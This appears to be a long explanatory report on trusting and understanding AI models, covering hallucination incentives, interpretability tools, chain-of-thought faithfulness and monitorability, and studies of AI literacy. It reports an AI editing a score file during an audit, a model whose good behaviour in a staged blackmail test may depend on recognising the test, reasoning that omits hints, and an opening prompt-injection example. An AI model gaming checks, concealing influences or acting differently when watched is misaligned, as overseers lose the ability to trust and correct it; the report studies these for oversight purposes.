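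Web pages and emails enter an agent's context as tokens, just as the user's instructions do. A stranger who hides an instruction in a web page may therefore be able to change what the agent does next. A supervisor who knows this has a reason to require approval before an agent that reads outside email pays an invoice. A general warning that agents sometimes make mistakes would not suggest this precaution.

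### What training rewards

Developers first train a model to predict the text in a huge collection, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to produce replies that people or automatic graders score highly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages contribute to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three tries, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper also reports the answers of three popular chatbots that were asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation. None searched the web, and none gave the right title or year.

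The explanation starts with pretraining. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that, roughly, a model fresh from pretraining has an error rate of at least twice its error rate on the sorting task:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

A model can easily tell correct answers from incorrect ones when there is a pattern to learn, as with spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from everyone else's. Kalai and Vempala derived a rule of thumb that a model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A user can apply this by trusting recalled facts less the more obscure they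 are.

Despite the proof, a finished product can avoid inventing facts by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't do this more often because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average and a blank scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. If the test deducts a point for a wrong answer, a guess scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, which is better than a blank only when *p* is above 50%.

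Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. If the test counts only correct answers, they score 60 and 64, so the guesser ranks higher. If each wrong answer also loses a point, they score 60 and 28. A developer who wants to top the first ranking therefore has a reason to train a model to guess.

The grader's score is a proxy for the user's aim, much as medical cost was a proxy for illness in the care-management tool. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, but it is the kind of failure to expect from such a proxy.

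### Why "AI hallucinates" says too little

A general warning about hallucination treats very different systems alike. AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions about law, health, business, software and other fields. Its main score adds a point for a right answer and takes one away for a wrong one, with no penalty for declining. It also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

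The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

These are not the shares of all answers that are wrong. To see what they mean for a user, suppose that two models with these rates each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and give no partial answers. (The 700 is invented.)

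| | Hallucination rate 4% | Hallucination rate 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong | 12 | 177 |
| Declined | 288 | 123 |
| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 1.7% | 20.2% |

Both users know that "AI hallucinates". The first could reasonably accept an answer when little is at stake. If the second did the same, one in five of the answers they accepted would be wrong.

A low rate doesn't show that a model has learned a lot, either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the largest share of questions correctly, 79%, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second. Someone who will check every answer anyway may reasonably prefer a model that attempts more questions.

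Rates can also change sharply from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later figure for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but it comes from a revised test without the easiest questions, so it doesn't show that the newer model is worse. The problem remained more than a year after Kalai and two colleagues at OpenAI had explained why it arises.

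Kalai and colleagues wanted the main rankings to stop rewarding guesses, and Artificial Analysis has moved some way towards this by making AA-Omniscience one of nine tests in its overall index. When Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on that index, Artificial Analysis cited lower hallucination as one reason in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

### Right once and right every time

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a system makes the same mistakes repeatedly or different ones each time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within each family differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times,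 without giving them search or other tools.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The five models averaged 86%.

If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, 16 tries in a row would succeed only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and would be right four times out of four on 97.5% of questions. When it gets one of these questions wrong, it nearly always does so on every try, so a user who asks again and receives the same answer has learned very little about whether it is correct.

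Changing the question slightly may reveal more. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. A supervisor who tests a system on one version of a task could easily miss the version it fails on.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures are not everyday error rates. They also don't show that people are more reliable than models. People working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, after the researchers had dropped the ones that people found hardest, and the best models did better than that on a single try. Models and people tend to fail on different kinds of questions. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest tasks.

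A model that can solve a difficult logic problem may still miscount the damaged panels in a photograph, so an insurance manager who judges it by human standards might trust it with a task it does badly. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers in the study, and giving the models more time to reason did little to reduce them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks.

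### What people infer from an answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its response to a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

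They argue that a model's performance in use depends partly on which questions people choose to give it:

performance in use = Σ *h*(*x*|*f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *h* is the probability that people give model *f* the question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Better answers raise *t*, but a misleading impression of the model can raise *h* for questions the model gets wrong.

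Their example compares a model that can only do arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. If people use the first model only for arithmetic, it is always right. If they conclude that the second can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions, it is right two-thirds of the time, even though it can do more than the first.

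Real models had gaps of this kind. In a puzzle about footballers who trade positions, Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly gave one player's final position, then failed on a very similar puzzle about another player. Vafa and colleagues trained a program to imitate how people revised their estimates, and used it to compare how well eight models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 matched them best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when people would use a model only if they were 99% sure of it, although all eight scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on that second measure. These models are now old, and people may have learned from experience since, so the study is better evidence about how misplaced trust arises than about how common it is now.

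People also find it hard to judge whether a model's answer is right. A model may give its chosen answer a probability of only 46%, yet its explanation may sound as confident as if the probability were 99%. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people could detect this uncertainty. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers read the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had assigned to the letters A to D. For short answers from GPT-4o, they asked the model whether its answer was true and read the probability it assigned to "true". Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

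The researchers used the same measure as the sepsis studies to test how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, but the participants scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Participants did better when the explanation's wording matched the model's internal probability, for example by opening with "I am not sure" when that probability was low. But their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because most of them lacked the expertise to find a better one. When participants changed the model's answer in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Recognising a doubtful answer helps only if the person can look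 it up, ask someone or leave the matter undecided.

Steyvers and colleagues used older models and deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the size of the gap may differ today. Showing users the model's confidence would not entirely remove the problem, since *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average.

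### A lawyer and a police force

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury on a flight, and in 2023 his lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions that did not exist. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order that June, Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who researched the brief, turned to ChatGPT because he had limited access to federal cases through his firm's usual service. He later testified that he had thought ChatGPT was a "super search engine" and had not imagined that it could make up cases.

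Schwartz couldn't find one of the decisions elsewhere, but thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and got the answer that it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases. When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they submitted text that ChatGPT had generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm.

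Schwartz did not know that ChatGPT was composing the citations instead of looking them up. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might have led him to ask the chatbot to confirm its answer, as he did. But the chatbot produced its second reply by the same process as the first, with the invented case now in the context. Someone who understood this would have looked up every citation in a legal database and taken a case's absence as a sign that it did not exist.

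In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. Evidence from West Midlands Police behind the decision cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. In January 2026, Chief Constable Craig Guildford told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force had found the match through a Google search. He then corrected this in a letter to the committee, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Copilot can search the web, which makes the mistake easier to understand. The invented match was not the only inaccuracy in the evidence, so it cannot account for the ban on its own.

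Whoever used Copilot needed to know that it writes its own reply even when it has searched the web, so the reply can contain a match that no web page mentions. Knowing this would have given them a reason to open the source or look at West Ham's published results, which would have shown within minutes that the match never happened. The senior officers did not know that the sentence had come from Copilot. An invented match looks like any other line in a police report, so nobody more senior has a particular reason to check it unless the person who adds it records where it came from.

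## How much can anyone know about how a large model reached an answer?

Checking the match in the Birmingham evidence would have shown that it was invented, but not why Copilot wrote about that match in particular. People can answer this kind of question about the first Epic sepsis model by examining its weights. Nobody, including the people who built it, can yet give a complete answer for a large language model.

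### Four kinds of knowledge

People who ask how a model works may mean any of four things. Suppose an insurer's assistant recommends refusing a claim for water damage.

| What someone might know | In the insurer's case | Who can know it |
|---|---|---|
| How developers trained the model | It learned from a huge collection of text, then from graded replies | The developer in detail, everyone else in outline |
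| How it generates any output | It draws one token at a time, given everything in the context | Anyone who takes the trouble to learn it |
| The computation behind this output | Which facts in the claim led to "refuse", and by what route | Nobody completely; specialists with access to the model's internals, in part |
| The model's own account | It replies that the policy excludes gradual leaks | Anyone who asks, but the account may not match the computation |

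Knowing exactly how a model was trained doesn't reveal how it computes an answer. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they don't write the rules the model ends up following. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies, which "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, titled one section of his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) "Intellect we don't fully understand".

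A developer can record everything a model calculates on the way to an answer, but that means billions of computations for every word, and none is labelled with what it represents, such as "gradual leak". Most users can't get even the unlabelled numbers. An insurer that uses Claude or GPT over the internet receives only text, and only the developer and anyone it gives access can examine the calculations. Outside researchers can examine those of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

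### Finding out what the numbers mean

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. At each stage of its calculation, a model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in those numbers that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then trace which features influence others on the way to the output.

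Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that a feature for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin", which suggested that the model had not simply memorised the answer. To test whether the Texas feature affected the answer or was only a by-product, they replaced it with the one for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento".

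In its simplest form, a swap of this kind is just addition and subtraction. If *a* is the list of activations, *t* and *c* are the patterns for Texas and California, and *s* is how strongly the first one is present, then:

*a*′ = *a* − *st* + *sc*

Everything else stays the same, so the swap must have caused the change in the answer.

The same research includes an example of a model's explanation differing from its computation. The researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the total, and the other worked out its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

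Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The explanation is a good way to check that 95 is right, but it is a false account of what the model did, so it doesn't help predict where the model's own method would fail.

Tracing can also show where errors are more likely. Anthropic found that Claude had a circuit, or chain of features, that by default produced a reply saying it lacked the information to answer. A feature for familiar names could switch this circuit off, as it did for the basketball player Michael Jordan but not for the unknown name Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin played chess. It could also invent an answer without any intervention when a name was familiar but the model had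 no other information about the person. Users therefore have reason to be especially careful with answers about people who are only slightly famous.

These examples were selected successes on short questions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the longer 2025 paper behind them, reports that tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. An insurance claim with its policy and correspondence can run to thousands of words.

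### What the tools of 2026 can read

Newer tools are quicker to use, partly because they are designed for a narrower question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Applied to the model's activations at a given moment, it gives a list of words that a person can read, including words that never appear in the question or the answer.

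When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the list before the model answered "8". Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". In another test, they replaced "France" with "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to China's, so the model was using the same internal representation for all four.

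But the patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those patterns. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The activity that kept it writing in Spanish was therefore outside the patterns the lens reads.

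Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review the work. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* discusses evidence from the swaps that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne identifies France as a separate step before answering. In the middle stages of the calculation, changing "France" worked significantly better than changing "Paris". If the model instead combined a general notion of Frenchness with the notion of a capital, the two changes should work about equally well, and the swaps would be less impressive. The reviewer found the evidence convincing, but pointed out that the lens shows which concepts are present, not how the model computes them, and expected it to miss some concepts and report others wrongly.

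It is hard to say how often the tool is wrong, because for most answers nobody has a correct account to compare its output with. One way around this is to train a model to have a known hidden habit and see whether the tool finds it. In a comment on the review, one reader described using the lens to detect when a 7-billion-parameter model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple comparison of word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the reader had set in advance as the threshold for success. The reader also found no sign that the lens reported hidden hints where there were none. This is one person's test on a small model, but it shows why decision-makers should not mistake a readable list of concepts for a proven detector.

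Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, an improved version from October that discards some of the noisiest data. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens, but they give no success rate and ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Even a success rate would not be comparable to the "quarter of prompts" from 2025, because finding an intermediate step is easier than explaining how the model reached an answer.

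Another approach produces explanations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. The better the rebuilt version, the more information the description must contain. The description could still be false, because the training did not explicitly reward faithfulness, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

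Knowledge inside a model is also less disorganized than researchers had feared. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons, the small units that make up the network. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

Even so, two of the leading teams no longer aim to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms fully. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18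 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. This doesn't prove that a full explanation is impossible, but it is a reason not to plan a purchase or a training programme around getting one soon.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is much easier to read than activations and requires no special tools, but it is a faithful explanation only if it describes the process that produced the answer.

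In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A, or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

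They also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. A reader who concluded that an unmentioned hint had played no part would nearly always have been wrong.

Those models are now old. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from March in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. A reader would have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases from the answers alone, and in 88% by also reading the reasoning. The 88% is higher than the 2025 figure, but the models and hints were different, so it doesn't show that reasoning has become more faithful.

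Many users see, at most, a summary of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May, OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the text itself, while Anthropic's default varied by model, with some of the newest showing no reasoning. A summary is one step further from the computation than the reasoning text, because a model writes the summary too.

### Is visible reasoning useful anyway?

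The best argument that a model's written reasoning is informative about how it reached an answer is based on how models are built. Korbak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that almost all leading models can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence while producing one token. To go further, a model has to write something down and use it as input for the next token. If a task needs enough steps, the reasoning text must therefore contain information that the model uses. People might still fail to understand that text, but so far most of it has been in ordinary language. The results of the hint tests may not apply to such tasks, because a model can follow a hint without needing to write anything about it.

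A chain of thought can also be useful without being fully faithful. It might leave out half of what influenced an answer and still reveal that an agent is about to delete the wrong files. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

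Internal tools have been useful in a similar, partial way. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The J-lens, one such tool, showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures. In a staged test that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and the model behaved well. When the researchers suppressed those patterns and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising a test. The outside reviewer thought the effect was probably real but warned that suppressing a pattern also changes which words the model is likely to write, which could itself affect its behaviour.

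None of this required a complete explanation, and a hospital or bank can benefit from such audits without carrying them out itself. But visible reasoning may become less informative. Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile. Their argument applies only to tasks with too many steps for a model to complete without writing, and the number of such tasks is shrinking. AISI estimates the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong student would need to solve them. Without written working, earlier models could solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, also without written working, solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. These figures don't translate directly to insurance claims, but they make it harder to assume that a model must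 have written out its reasoning to reach a difficult answer.

The outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' limited control over their written reasoning as a reassuring sign. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI had found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), that models with better pretraining can reason more without writing, and that later training can increase their control over what they write. They call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

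In December, AISI came to a similar view from testing models before release (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. In May, the institute had judged in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that existing oversight methods largely worked for the systems of the time.

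The trend may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning text is informative about its output. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, and the reasoning became more informative in all three. Only the developers of the largest commercial models can determine whether it works as well on those.

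### What a decision-maker can do

Stated reasoning is evidence to check and not a record of the process. Suppose the insurer's assistant supports its recommendation with these statements:

- the policy excludes gradual leaks
- the plumber's report dates the leak to several months before the claim
- the customer's address played no part in the recommendation

The claims handler can check the first two by opening the policy and the report. If both are right, they may justify a refusal whether or not they produced the recommendation, much as carrying the 1 confirms that 36 + 59 is 95. The third is about the computation, and no document in the file can confirm it.

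A supervisor can still test whether the address affects the recommendation, using the method Yanda Chen and colleagues used with hints. Because answers vary from one try to the next, they could submit the same claim 20 times with the original address and 20 times with an address in another district. If the assistant recommends refusal 4 times with the first address and 15 times with the second, the address matters, whatever reasons the assistant gives. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it won't show how the address affects the answer, and it can only find an influence that somebody thought to look for. A result for one claim also may not hold for others.

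A training course can teach staff how developers train a model, how it generates text, and how to run a test like this one, but not why the assistant recommended refusing a particular claim, because specialists don't know that either. An instructor who gives the model's own explanation instead would be teaching the equivalent of "it carried the 1", and staff would leave more confident but with a false picture of the system. A buyer should be equally wary of a vendor who offers a full explanation of every answer, and should ask how the vendor tested whether those explanations match what the model computes.

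## Do people who know more about AI in general rely on it better?

A course on how developers train language models and how the models generate text would teach the insurer's staff about AI in general, but not about the assistant they use. It might lead them to check the assistant's recommendations more carefully, or make them confident enough to skip checking. Most of the evidence compares people who already know more about AI with people who know less, and such comparisons can't show that the knowledge caused any difference in how they rely on it.

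### A curve with a peak in the middle

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

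They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it and people who knew a little to trust it too much, because beginners often overestimate how well they understand a subject. People who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as it deserved. To test this, they gave each participant a score for "AI background", made up of three parts:

- familiarity (two-fifths of the score): how much the person had heard or read about AI
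- experience (two-fifths): whether the person could program, and had used products such as translation apps and recognised them as AI
- knowledge (one-fifth): two quiz questions

The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after advice from the AI.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
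| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall match the prediction, but the falling part depends on few people. If *p* is the chance of changing an answer, *B* the background score and *c* a constant for everything else, the fitted curve is:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *c* + 1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

The curve peaks at a score of 0.42, and three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The plain averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22. The 16% appears to be the curve's value at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, the highest score anyone reached, the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

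A bigger difficulty is that the rate of switching counts people who change a wrong answer to a right one, and so use the advice well, the same as people who change a right answer to a wrong one. Horowitz and Kahn interpret a low rate as aversion among people with no background in AI and as balanced judgement among people with a lot, but the rate alone can't distinguish the two.

There is better evidence on accuracy, but only for participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among their switches that either corrected an error or introduced one, corrections made up around 50% for people with the least AI background and nearly 70% for those with the most. This is consistent with better reliance, but AI background was not randomly assigned, and people with more of it may also have tried harder or seen the differences between aircraft more easily.

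The knowledge part of the score is also weak. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions fully right. For one question, as printed in a later study by the same researchers, people had to tick every correct statement in a list of three. The other was about which types of AI exist, and its options included "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning", the standard names for three ways of training a system. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement and picked at random from the second question's five substantive answers would get both questions right one time in 40. At that rate, 9,000 guessers would produce about 225 perfect scores. Many people presumably chose "I don't know", but we can't learn much about people who know a lot from a quiz that almost nobody passes. The combined score mainly measures exposure to AI.

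### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets knew more about AI. Their average background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the comparison group, and 14% of the cadets got both quiz questions right.

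The main comparison used only the easier trials, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Of all these trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

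The cadets also had more chances to be misled. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can only change the answer of someone who was right at first, and the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public group got 52%, barely better than guessing. This difference in skill could instead explain the result, because people who can identify the aircraft have more reason to reject wrong advice than people who are guessing.

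Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they can't prove it. If knowledge of AI were the reason, people with higher background scores should have followed wrong advice less often. But in a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, background scores, trust in AI and practice scores had no detectable effect. Cadets still had about 60% lower odds of following wrong advice, so something these measures missed must account for most of the gap.

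The regression doesn't entirely rule out an effect of AI knowledge. It tested for a straight-line relationship, and such a test can miss one that rises and then falls. Five practice rounds are also a rough measure of skill.

The two groups also took part three years apart. The public group took part in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on current technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. Both points are reasonable, but without a public group from 2025, nobody can separate the effect of being a cadet from that of three more years of living with AI.

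The study reports almost no difference between the groups in the opposite error, rejecting right advice, with rates of 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures can't be taken literally, because the advice was right in only about half the trials, and both groups would have had to reject right advice about nine times out of ten. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed an answer. The totals make sense only if participants who were right from the start, and whose answers the AI confirmed, were counted as rejecting its advice. The study therefore doesn't show how often either group rejected a useful correction.

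One comparison did involve random assignment, between advisers described as extensively tested and advisers described as still in training. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was "tested", and in 4.6% when it was in training. The public group changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%. Paying attention to testing is sensible in general, but in this experiment the "tested" advisers were right no more often than the others.

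### Less knowledge, more willingness to use AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found across seven studies that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. People may expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior managers at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

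The researchers measured AI knowledge with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions. In one study, 1,006 US adults rated whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or a funny story, on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the AI). Each additional right answer on the 25-question test was associated with a 0.10-point lower preference for AI, so a person with 18 right answers would be expected to be half a point lower on the preference scale than a person with 13.

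Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a joke without having a sense of humour may be impressed that it can. People with lower scores did agree more often that AI seemed magical. They also rated AI as less capable and feared it more, so a higher opinion of its abilities can't explain their willingness to use it.

If a sense of magic explains the pattern, the pattern should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In the last study, it reversed for those tasks. Each additional right answer went with a rise of 0.08 in the preference for AI on them, compared with a drop of 0.12 on tasks that did seem to need human qualities.

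The link may also be weaker for chatbots than for other products. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study in which 401 people reported how often they used five kinds of AI tool. For image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps, a score one standard deviation higher (about two more right answers out of 17) was associated with 32% lower odds of having used the tool in the previous six months. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6% lower, which could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the personal traits that Tully and colleagues had adjusted for, Inouzhe Valdes found that knowledge predicted less frequent use of writing assistants, but the link was still weaker than for the other tools.

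None of this measures whether people rely on AI appropriately. A claims handler who is eager to use an AI assistant may still check every recommendation, while a reluctant colleague may accept whatever it produces once the employer requires its use. But willingness affects which tasks people hand over. If the staff who know least about AI hand over the most, the people least prepared to recognise bad outputs may see the most of them.

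### More knowledge, worse judgement of oneself

In a study in *Computers in Human Behavior*, people used ChatGPT to solve logic problems from the US law school admission test and then estimated how well they had done. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates. People did better with ChatGPT but still overestimated their results. Most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, and they often pasted in the question and accepted the answer.

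Normally, people who do badly at a task overestimate themselves the most. In a study of people using ChatGPT, that pattern disappeared, and those who considered themselves more AI literate were more overconfident. RealKM Magazine's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* reports that higher AI literacy was linked to less accurate self-assessment in both of the study's samples, of 240 and 452 people.

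This is a warning for anyone who would let staff decide when to check an AI's answers, because people who overestimate how well they did with ChatGPT have less reason to check. But the university describes the more literate participants by how they saw themselves, and people who rate their AI skills generously may rate their test results generously too. The correlation could then reflect general confidence rather than knowledge of AI. It also doesn't show that the more literate participants accepted more wrong answers, because it concerns how people judged their performance.

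### What a five-minute video can change

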